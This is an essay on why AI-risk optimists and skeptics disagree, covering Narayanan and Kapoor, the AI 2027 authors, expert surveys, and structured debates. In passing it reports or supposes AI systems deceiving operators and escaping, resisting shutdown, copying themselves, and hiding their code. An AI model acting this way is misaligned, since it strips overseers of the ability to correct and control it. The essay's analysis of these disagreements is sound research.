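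The views in the bundle are also easier to separate than Narayanan and Kapoor's description suggests. They say that their case about the economy and their case about safety rest on largely different arguments, so it is coherent to accept one and doubt the other. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that many readers have done so. One of them is the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI is changing the job market slowly but worries about cyberattacks and biological threats. His views are consistent because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, a company has to reorganize before it gets much out of AI, but an attacker doesn't.

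### Talking past each other

Narayanan and Kapoor give several examples of how hard it is to communicate across worldviews. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and considers their lack of a concrete scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think writing such scenarios only makes sense within the other worldview, because human and political choices could lead to radically different futures.

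Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes the same exchange from the other side in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). His group could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any date, so he guessed their timescale from their remark that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted electricity, which came some 50 to 100 years later.

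Here the two sides come close to disagreeing about basic rules of evidence. One side wants dates so that it can tell who was right, and the other thinks the dates would be made up. But Narayanan and Kapoor also have an ordinary reason for refusing to give them. They point to a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, another *AI 2027* author, about what 2026 would look like. They consider his predictions about the technology remarkably accurate and those about its social effects mostly wrong, and he has conceded the second point. Someone who won't forecast social effects because earlier forecasts went badly is relying on a track record, so a run of good forecasts ought to change their mind.

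The two sides also attach very different importance to recursive self-improvement. Alexander expects AI to enter such a loop within two to ten years, and thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do will then be moot. The question is a *crux* for him, meaning that its answer would change his view of the main issue, and he is surprised that they treat it as a minor one. They do so because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, such as the time it takes to test a drug on people, and a system can't remove these by improving its own design. Yet they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement. Both sides therefore agree that recursive self-improvement would be evidence against the thesis, but they disagree about how strong that evidence would be (its likelihood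 ratio).

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there will be a single, discontinuous moment when self-improvement begins, and Alexander doesn't expect one either. In his group's model, progress is continuous but becomes extremely steep.

A third example concerns what counts as evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people were disappointed, and interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor found the surge strange, because they didn't think a disappointing model should make anyone more sympathetic to their view, or that a breakthrough the next day should make anyone more doubtful of it.

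Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if AI's abilities grow quickly, so news about those abilities is weak evidence for or against their view. But they name other findings that would matter more, so the view does not seem immune to all evidence, which would be a mark of a hinge. They want to develop an early warning system that shows when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. They say that crossing such thresholds would challenge their theses much more.

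Still, they go too far in saying that a breakthrough shouldn't count at all. They have since agreed that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if within a decade somebody develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything top people can. If they give this a 5 percent chance, they can be at most 95 percent confident in their view. If a breakthrough raises the chance to 10 percent, that limit falls to 90 percent. They could avoid this only by arguing that the breakthrough doesn't bring such AI any closer.

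### Alexander's reply

Alexander calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic" and says his strongest possible reply is everything his group has written, as we would expect from someone defending a worldview. But he then argues against six separate claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it, that speculative risks deserve low priority, and that we needn't prepare for distant ones.

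The dispute over what limits the speed of AI development is an ordinary disagreement about what causes a delay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving cars took more than two decades to get working because developers couldn't safely let them gather experience on the roads any faster. Alexander replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so nothing about driving itself requires decades. He blames the amount of data that current AI needs to learn a skill, and sees no reason why future AI couldn't learn from much less.

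Narayanan and Kapoor trust the methods that already protect computer systems to keep AI under control. For example, people defend themselves against fraudulent emails with filters and browser warnings, and don't rely on word processors that refuse to write such emails. Alexander agrees that similar methods will work while AI is roughly as capable as people. He doubts they would stop a far more capable opponent, just as a good password keeps out an ordinary criminal but not the Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. Spy agencies face opponents of that kind, so they also care whether their own staff are loyal, and Alexander thinks AI companies should care about alignment for the same reason. Both sides could accept this comparison and still disagree about how capable AI will become.

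The argument over speculative risks is harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and research could show this. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. Alexander doesn't think the distinction holds up, because unknown facts could also determine whether a nuclear war happens. He also recalls that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the danger of a COVID pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. He objects to treating great uncertainty about a danger as certainty that we are safe. The two sides disagree here about what to do when there is an argument for a danger but no track record, so they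 may be using different rules of evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought he had mostly talked past them. They have good grounds for this complaint in one case. They had predicted that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, and Alexander replied that there is no reason evolution would have pushed human ability to its limit. But they had explained in the essay that by human ability they mean what people can do with their tools, including AI, rather than something fixed by biology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes their claim true by definition, because every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people.

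Narayanan and Kapoor and Alexander misunderstood each other over the words "human ability", but they still disagree when the dispute is stated without them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI working alone will never predict elections much better than a trained team with simple software. Alexander thinks there is probably some room for improvement and sees no reason why the limit should lie at the level people have reached.

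The word "normal" has caused confusion too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, asks how the word can fit the future Narayanan seemed to describe in an interview, in which company heads leave most big decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

### What the two sides agreed on when they met

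At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor spent two days with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and one of the *AI 2027* authors looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. In November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues 2025) listed eleven points that both sides accept.

The points of agreement closest to their dispute concern strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as top people, and can do virtually everything those people do, but faster and cheaper. Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, and accept that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI must not control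 critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

People who could hardly understand each other could not have written this statement. It is hard to imagine the creationist Henry and the geologist Richard agreeing in advance on a finding that would refute one of their views. The people who wrote it wanted to find common ground, though, and other members of the two camps might have found less. The work of Acemoglu and colleagues also suggests that people can agree about what will happen in the next few years and still disagree about what it will mean.

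The remaining disagreement is mainly about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can develop it in a laboratory. They think it would take a long exchange between AI systems and the real world, which would limit the pace. The *AI 2027* authors expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. When the statement appeared, three of them had median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for the arrival of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

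### Two outlooks among AI experts

These are the views of a few prominent writers. To survey AI experts more broadly, Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of them were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent did safety research. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale.

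Respondents who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". The rival outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is the belief that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

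The two outlooks overlap more than Field's labels suggest. In the whole sample, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both statements, although Field assigns the statements to opposite outlooks.

Field also asked how well respondents knew terms from safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among those familiar with it, 29 percent expected AI to be a tool without its own goals, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it. Another term was "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among those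 who knew this term well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

The disagreement may come from a gap in information. People who have never heard the argument for instrumental convergence may assume that switching AI off is easy. If that is why they aren't worried, hearing the argument could change their minds. Field suspects that skepticism comes more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises. But this fits badly with his other conclusion, that experts hold two distinct worldviews, because if skeptics just haven't heard the arguments, we don't need a rival worldview to explain why they aren't persuaded.

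Skeptics can explain the same numbers by selection, since people who already worry about AI read safety research and people who find the worry silly don't. Similarly, people who know astrology's vocabulary are probably more likely to believe in it, but that doesn't show that everyone else doubts it out of ignorance. Skeptics can also point out that the more concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts, so they may be the ones who lack information.

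The sample gives skeptics some further support. At most ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of these came from the Cambridge fellowship program that funded the survey. Their average rating of the claim about turning AI off was 1.29, where 1 means strong disagreement, so hardly any of them could have agreed with it. At most about 25 respondents knew "scalable oversight" well or fairly well. If this group included all the safety researchers, leaving those researchers out would raise the 15 percent to about 25 percent and shrink the gap between the two groups from 26 percentage points to around 16.

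The correlations are also modest. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity account for roughly 5 percent of the variation in answers. Self-selection may have distorted this figure, since only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied.

Field also tried to change respondents' minds by randomly assigning each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. Field takes this as support for the idea of robust worldviews, but the evidence is weak. The reading took less than five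 minutes, and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text. With groups this small, he could have detected only a large change. A respondent who put the risk at one in a thousand could also have doubled that estimate and still ticked the same box.

To test whether studying the safety literature makes people worried or worried people choose to study it, a researcher would have to assign skeptics at random to study it for several weeks. If they became more worried than a comparison group, that would suggest that a lack of information explained some of their skepticism. If they learned the arguments and became no more worried, the researcher would still need to find out why.

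### From poor communication to bedrock

People can find it very hard to communicate even when their disagreement hasn't reached bedrock. Two people who share no language might argue for an hour about whether a shop opens on Sundays, when a translator could settle it in a minute. Some of the trouble between the AI camps seems to be of this kind. By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations with people from the other side. They found these more useful than written replies because both sides could ask stupid questions before anything became public.

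A bundle of beliefs also differs from a hinge because its holder can defend each belief by citing the others. This can make the bundle hard to dislodge, since a person who loses one argument can fall back on several others. But evidence against one belief also weakens the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this when they say that, if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale.

Narayanan and Kapoor may come closer to a hinge-like commitment when they explain why they expect AI to follow the path of electricity and the internet. A concerned person can accept all the detailed history they cite and still ask why it should apply to a machine that does research on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such a machine would still face external limits, and the concerned person asks how they know those limits would hold. If they can reply only that such limits always have held, they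 are assuming that the future will resemble the past.

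## The view that the dispute is about causes and forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside the laboratory to slow AI down, and their critics expect AI to get around those limits. We may not need rival worldviews to explain this disagreement. Two engineers can disagree about whether a dam will hold while agreeing about the weight of the water, the state of the concrete and how terrible a flood would be. They have different models of how dams fail, so they make different forecasts, and a closer inspection or a very wet spring could lead them to agree.

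The best evidence that the AI dispute is of this ordinary kind comes from *Why They Disagree*, the study of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. In it, three business-school researchers, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, used language models to find the exact premises on which the guests contradict each other.

### How the study took arguments apart

Fridman usually talks to a guest for two or three hours, which gives people time to explain their reasons. Koçak and colleagues used episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except two they couldn't get. Language models summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then split the summaries into conclusions and the premises supporting them. This produced 1,943 conclusions. A typical argument had five premises.

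Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each step separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. The models also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had not stated. For example, someone who argues that AI will be safe because people design it presumably assumes that designers get what they intend. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise.

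The models sorted the premises into five types. Factual premises are about how things are or were, and forecasts are about how they will be. Causal premises are about what leads to what. Definitional premises are about what a word covers, and evaluative premises are about whether something is good or bad.

For existential risk, the models compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, skipping pairs that came from the same guest. They classified the two conclusions as inconsistent with each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs. They then searched for the premises on which the two guests disagreed, and separated the *root divergences*, which don't depend on any other divergence, from the rest. If two people disagree about whether it will rain and whether to take an umbrella, the rain is probably the root, because they would agree about the umbrella once they agreed about the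 rain.

### What the guests disagreed about

Guests state far more facts than definitions, so they have more chances to disagree about facts. To account for this, Koçak and colleagues compared each premise type's share of the root divergences with its share of all premises in the paired arguments. The table gives both shares for existential risk and for a second debate, about AI companions and human relationships.

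| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of roots | AI companionship: share of premises | AI companionship: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 10.4% |

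On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts make up about two-fifths of the premises but two-thirds of the roots. Guests disagree about facts only half as often as we would expect from how many facts they state, and they also disagree about values less often than expected. A few have unusual values. One argued that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a disease, because the AI might go on to do something interesting. But most of the dispute is about what AI will do and why. Koçak and colleagues point out that a separate project found the same thing when it had the two sides argue at length.

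The optimists and pessimists also used much the same mix of premise types when they discussed the same topic. This is some evidence that the two sides follow the same rules of evidence. If optimists argued mainly from the historical record and pessimists mainly from abstract mechanisms, we might expect optimists to state more facts and pessimists to make more causal claims. The test is crude, though, because it counts a fact about steam engines and a fact about chatbots as the same type of premise.

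Values and definitions together account for 40 percent of the roots of the debate about AI companionship, compared with 15 percent for the debate about existential risk. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, told Fridman that 80 percent of conversations with them make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman prefers real human contact and dislikes the idea of AI replacing it, and better measurements of users' moods would not settle that disagreement.

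This contrast is tentative because the companionship debate supplied only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Values and definitions made up a larger share of the disagreements than of the premises, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Koçak and colleagues observe that Huberman doesn't contest Kuyda's measurements, but he was talking about AI personas on dating sites rather than answering her, and may not have been asked about them.

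### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One pair of guests illustrates the percentages for existential risk. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks and can manage them by developing AI gradually. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks controlling superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven points on which the two men's arguments conflict, and classified three of them as roots.

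LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree partly about forecasts. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge through a series of slightly smarter systems, starting with ones about as smart as a cat, which would let engineers add safeguards at each stage. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving until they modify themselves, while also dealing with people who mean harm. The two also disagree about causes. LeCun thinks many groups will build AI and can use the good systems against any that go rogue, whereas Yampolskiy thinks an existential disaster would leave nobody a second chance.

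The models classified the third root as factual. LeCun says that throughout history people have found countermeasures to new technologies, in a continuing game of cat and mouse. Yampolskiy doesn't think this history applies when people couldn't recover from even a single disaster.

The other four conflicts concern whether gradual safeguards can work, whether engineers can make AI obey, whether improving AI makes it safer, and whether AI is more like a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine. In the models' analysis, all four stem from the forecast about gradual progress. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the whole disagreement comes down to three specific, researchable questions.

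This seems too optimistic, because agreeing about the pace would not necessarily settle the other four conflicts. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully verify a program that rewrites itself, and that such a program could store parts of its code elsewhere. He could believe both and still accept that such a program will take 30 years to arrive.

The two men also seem to want different levels of safety. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades without first finding a general theory of safety. Turbojets still fail occasionally. Yampolskiy wants a guarantee, which he compares to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. LeCun could concede that nobody can give such a guarantee and still call the risk manageable. The models didn't list this difference as a conflict, but it might remain even if the two men agreed completely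 about how AI works.

The root about countermeasures is close to the first of the three candidate hinges, that the future resembles the past. Classifying it as factual doesn't make it easier to investigate, because if a disaster left no survivors, nobody could record the exception to LeCun's pattern.

### How reliable the percentages are

Fridman's guests aren't a representative sample of AI experts or of the public. Their interviews span eight years, and the models paired arguments without regard to date, so some apparent conflicts may be between a guest who had seen only the AI of 2018 and one who had seen the AI of 2025. The study also covers only the reasons guests gave, which may not be the ones that convinced them.

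Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the later steps, in which the models located conflicts, sorted them by type and identified the roots. On existential risk, both DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict 74 percent of the time. When they did, they agreed about its type 85 percent of the time. In 73 percent of cases, both matched the final classification of whether a conflict was a root.

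The thousands of pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so one unusual guest can affect many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of the conclusions and recalculating. The share of causal roots exceeds the share of causal premises by 11.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.4 to 16.9. The general pattern is probably real, even if the exact figures aren't very reliable.

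### Whether a causal claim can be bedrock

A more serious problem is that the type of a premise doesn't show how firmly a person holds it, or what would make them give it up. In the philosophers' standard example of deep disagreement, Henry, the young-earth creationist, disagrees with his neighbor Richard. The models would classify "The earth is no more than 6,000 years old" as a factual premise and "A great flood laid down the fossils" as a causal one, so the disagreement would look like an ordinary dispute about facts and causes.

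A root is the point where two recorded arguments first conflict, which isn't the same as bedrock, because an argument on a podcast stops when the guest stops explaining or Fridman changes the subject. The models supplied unstated premises, but only those an argument needed to make sense. A historian's argument about a letter makes sense without the premise that the past existed, so a model would not need to add it.

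The study's own results include disputes about rules of evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions and contradict themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, described step by step how an AI system could deceive its operators and escape. The models identified two roots of the disagreement: whether such arguments have testable content and whether they are coherent. They classified the first as factual and the second as causal, but Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the two men partly disagree about what kind of claim can count as evidence.

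None of the five types is reserved for disputes about rules of evidence. When a model labeled a conflict "epistemic" because it concerned whether a probability estimate justified action, Koçak and colleagues moved it to the evaluative category. They made only 11 such changes, which barely affected the totals. But because these disputes are scattered among the factual, causal and evaluative types, the percentages don't show how common they are. Koçak and colleagues recognize this limitation and suggest studying such disputes separately.

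We can tell whether a causal premise is hinge-like by asking how its holder would respond to contrary evidence. Five guests argued that AI has no motive to threaten people, because people design it and it didn't evolve to compete or dominate. If a model resisted being switched off in a test, one of these guests might reply, perhaps correctly, that the testers provoked it. The premise would be an ordinary belief if the guest also said what kind of test would be fair. But a guest who dismissed every possible test in advance, on the grounds that a designed object cannot have motives, would be using the premise to decide what counts as evidence.

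### Looking for cruxes

People can also look for the source of a disagreement by questioning each other. In 2016 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, published a method for doing this called *double crux*. Two people who disagree about one claim look for a second claim that they also disagree about, and each would change their mind about the first if they turned out to be wrong about the second.

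CFAR's example is a dispute about school uniforms. One person favors them, believing they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks they have no such effect. If each would switch sides on learning they were wrong about this effect, they have found a double crux, and they can agree about what to investigate while still disagreeing about uniforms.

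To use the method, people first replace vague terms with specific cases. Each person lists their own cruxes, and then they compare lists. When they find a promising crux, they imagine learning the answer and check whether they would change their minds. If the claim is still too vague to investigate, they look for a crux for that claim, and repeat this until they reach one they can look up or test.

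Double crux is harder to use when someone has many reasons, none of them decisive. Of the two imaginary people discussed earlier, the skeptic gave each of the five premises of the argument for catastrophe 25 percent, and the concerned person gave each 90 percent. Raising one of the skeptic's figures to 90 percent would increase the skeptic's total only from about 0.1 percent to 0.35 percent. Lowering one of the concerned person's figures to 25 percent would cut that person's total from 59 percent to about 16 percent. The same premise could be a crux for the concerned person and make little practical difference to the skeptic. Critics of the method therefore recommend that each person rank their reasons by how much losing each one would change their estimate, and discuss the top ones first.

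Sometimes a crux is something a person takes for granted. A CFAR instructor gives the example of someone with many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 meters per second squared, such as textbooks and school experiments. If they learned they were on the moon, those reasons would all become irrelevant, though none would be false. Two people may likewise accept the same evidence about AI and disagree about which parts of it matter. Such an assumption can look like a hinge, but evidence can correct it, since the person could look out of a window and see that they were on the moon.

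CFAR admits that some people quickly come to feel that their position is fundamental and can't be broken down further. It suggests that they stop asking why they believe it and instead describe what they expect to happen if they are right. This sometimes brings out causal beliefs that they hadn't been able to state. The feeling that a position is fundamental is therefore weak evidence that it is.

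### The joint statement

The *AI 2027* and normal-technology authors met in July 2025 and looked for something like a double crux about the near future. They couldn't find one, and the statement of common ground that Asterisk published that November helps explain why.

Both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might beat human experts on all the standard tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had cited for their main 2025 models. High scores on these tests therefore can't show which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the tests measure what people want to know, since a system could be superb at fixing the software bugs in a test and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* team agree that test scores exaggerate how useful AI is, but think the exaggeration is smaller. They regard tests of research engineering as important evidence of how soon AI could automate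 AI research. The two sides disagree about how much the scores exaggerate, which people can measure by comparing them with what AI achieves at work.

Both sides also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They disagreed about how long such failures would last, which time will settle. The *AI 2027* side thought the failures would probably disappear within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer.

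The joint statement also records a change of mind. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, three of its authors had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for strong AGI. By November they had moved these dates two to four years later because of events since April and improvements to their forecasting model. They were treating the dates as ordinary forecasts. The revisions are weaker evidence of how they treat the more basic assumption that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research, because they could change the dates without questioning it.

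The two sides agreed on some policies without settling their disagreement over forecasts. They support independent audits of advanced AI and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and they think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also promised to develop measurements that would help show which of their two predicted futures is coming before it arrives.

### Whether new evidence could settle it

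Such measurements may be hard to find. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the July workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology easily talked past each other because they had different models of how AI would automate AI research.

In one model, AI first makes researchers perhaps 20 percent more productive, then 10 times as productive, then 100 times, because each improvement helps produce the next. Another model uses Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the slow parts of a process limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on writing code and running experiments and 20 on deciding what to try. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that part instantly,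 the project would still take 20 days, which is five times faster. People who expect an explosion think AI will soon shorten those 20 days too.

In a third model, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. In one version of the first model, AI automates more and more of the research, but the improvements become too small to sustain the acceleration.

Toner and colleagues warn that people on both sides can explain away evidence against them. In 2025, AI was surprisingly bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress could blame the software connecting the AI to the computer. When AI automates more research tasks, those who expect fast progress can say that it will now automate the rest sooner, and those who expect slow progress can say that these were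 the easy tasks.

Each of these explanations implies a prediction, even though offering them looks like protecting a hinge. If poor software is the problem, AI should use computers well once the software improves. If AI has automated only the easy tasks, progress should slow when those run out. A person who agrees to such a test and accepts the result is reasoning about causes in the normal way. Someone who invented a new explanation after every failure would give us better grounds to suspect a hinge. The participants also broadly agreed that an explosion of AI progress is possible and that governments should prepare for it. Neither side ruled out what the other expected, whereas people reasoning from opposed hinges do.

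Some evidence would favor one causal model over another. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over their old work, that would support the model in which people remain necessary. Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task. If it comes to need very little, AI that is good at research could quickly become good at other things. If it still needs a lot of data or a long series of real-world experiments, that would take longer, and governments would have time to respond. The need for data and experiments also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that strong AGI would require a long exchange with the real world.

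Researchers have started to design tests that address these questions more closely than standard ones do. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) turn to tests in open-ended, real-world settings. Narayanan and Toner took part, but none of the *AI 2027* authors did. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces a "shadow evaluation", in which AI agents work on the research question behind an unpublished paper they haven't seen, and the people who wrote the paper grade the agents' work.

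These graders know the subject well, but they also know that an AI did the work, and they have already answered the question their own way, so they might mark down a good approach because it isn't theirs. A skeptic and a concerned person could reduce this problem by grading the same work separately, after first writing down what grade would change their forecasts. If they gave similar grades and still drew opposite conclusions, they would know that they disagreed about what good AI research leads to, and could look for a crux there.

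## What eight weeks of structured argument between the two sides showed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran something close to a direct experiment on the dispute. For eight weeks, 11 concerned and 11 skeptical people argued and looked for cruxes together. This format, called an *adversarial collaboration*, requires participants to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, then in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The participants were judging the AI of 2023, when GPT-4 had just come out.

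The project grew out of a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median *superforecaster*, a person with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a year or so, put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics said that the participants had barely engaged with each other, and that none of the experts could make the case for AI risk well.

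### Who took part and how far they moved

This time the institute chose people who would engage. Of the 11 skeptics, nine were superforecasters and two were subject specialists, and all had given good reasons in the tournament for an estimate below 1 percent. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics read introductions to AI risk, and most of them questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarize the other's view.

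Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median odds fell from 333 times the skeptics' to 208 times.

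Even this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI risk, including one who went from 60 to 30 percent. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One skeptic doubled a very low estimate because most other people's were higher. Another thought there was about a 50 percent chance they would change their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward, and realized that their current forecast was probably too low. This reasoning is sound, because expecting to raise a forecast later is a reason to raise it now.

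### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and different worldviews.

To check whether participants had engaged poorly with the other side's arguments, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. Concerned participants listed the same points when they described the skeptics' case. The skeptics also described the other side's case well, although they left out one concerned participant's argument that survival would also require many things to go right.

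Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against poor engagement in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. In one recorded call, Blake (all participants' names are pseudonyms), a skeptic, granted that AI might become able to cause extinction and wasn't sure that people would invent adequate safeguards in time. Wesley, who was concerned, couldn't see how anyone could think that and still put the risk at only one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for a million possibilities that nobody had thought of. Wesley then asked why people would survive in nearly all of them, and both Wesley and the moderator were still confused when the call ended.

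The result still counts against Field's suspicion that skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. These skeptics spent weeks on that literature, and their median rose by 0.02 percentage points. There was no comparison group of skeptics who read something else, but with so little movement, a comparison is unlikely to have revealed a large effect.

### What the answer to a question is worth

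If the two sides disagree because they expect different things to happen by 2030, finding out what happens should bring their views closer together. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be after a "yes". The organizers then calculated the implied likelihood of catastrophe after a "no".

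They ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much a person can expect to learn about the main issue from the answer. A question scores well if the person is unsure of the answer and it could change their estimate a lot. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7 percent. These figures are consistent, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20.

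The calculation uses a scoring rule that rewards forecasters for having given a high probability to what actually happens. When Alice replaces an old estimate *q* with a better-informed estimate *p*, her expected improvement in score is

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

With logarithms to base 10, this comes to 0.00797 if AI behaves in this way and 0.00267 if it doesn't. The value of the question is the average of the two, weighted by how likely Alice thinks each answer is: 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth about 0.217 to her. Her question is worth about 2 percent of that, which made it about as good as the concerned group's better questions. When the organizers took each person's own best question, the median was 5.3 percent of the value of certainty for the concerned group and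 9.5 percent for the skeptics.

Anyone with a very low estimate of the risk of catastrophe can expect only small changes to it on average. A consistent skeptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent can expect at most a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. So we can't take a small expected change as a sign of a closed mind.

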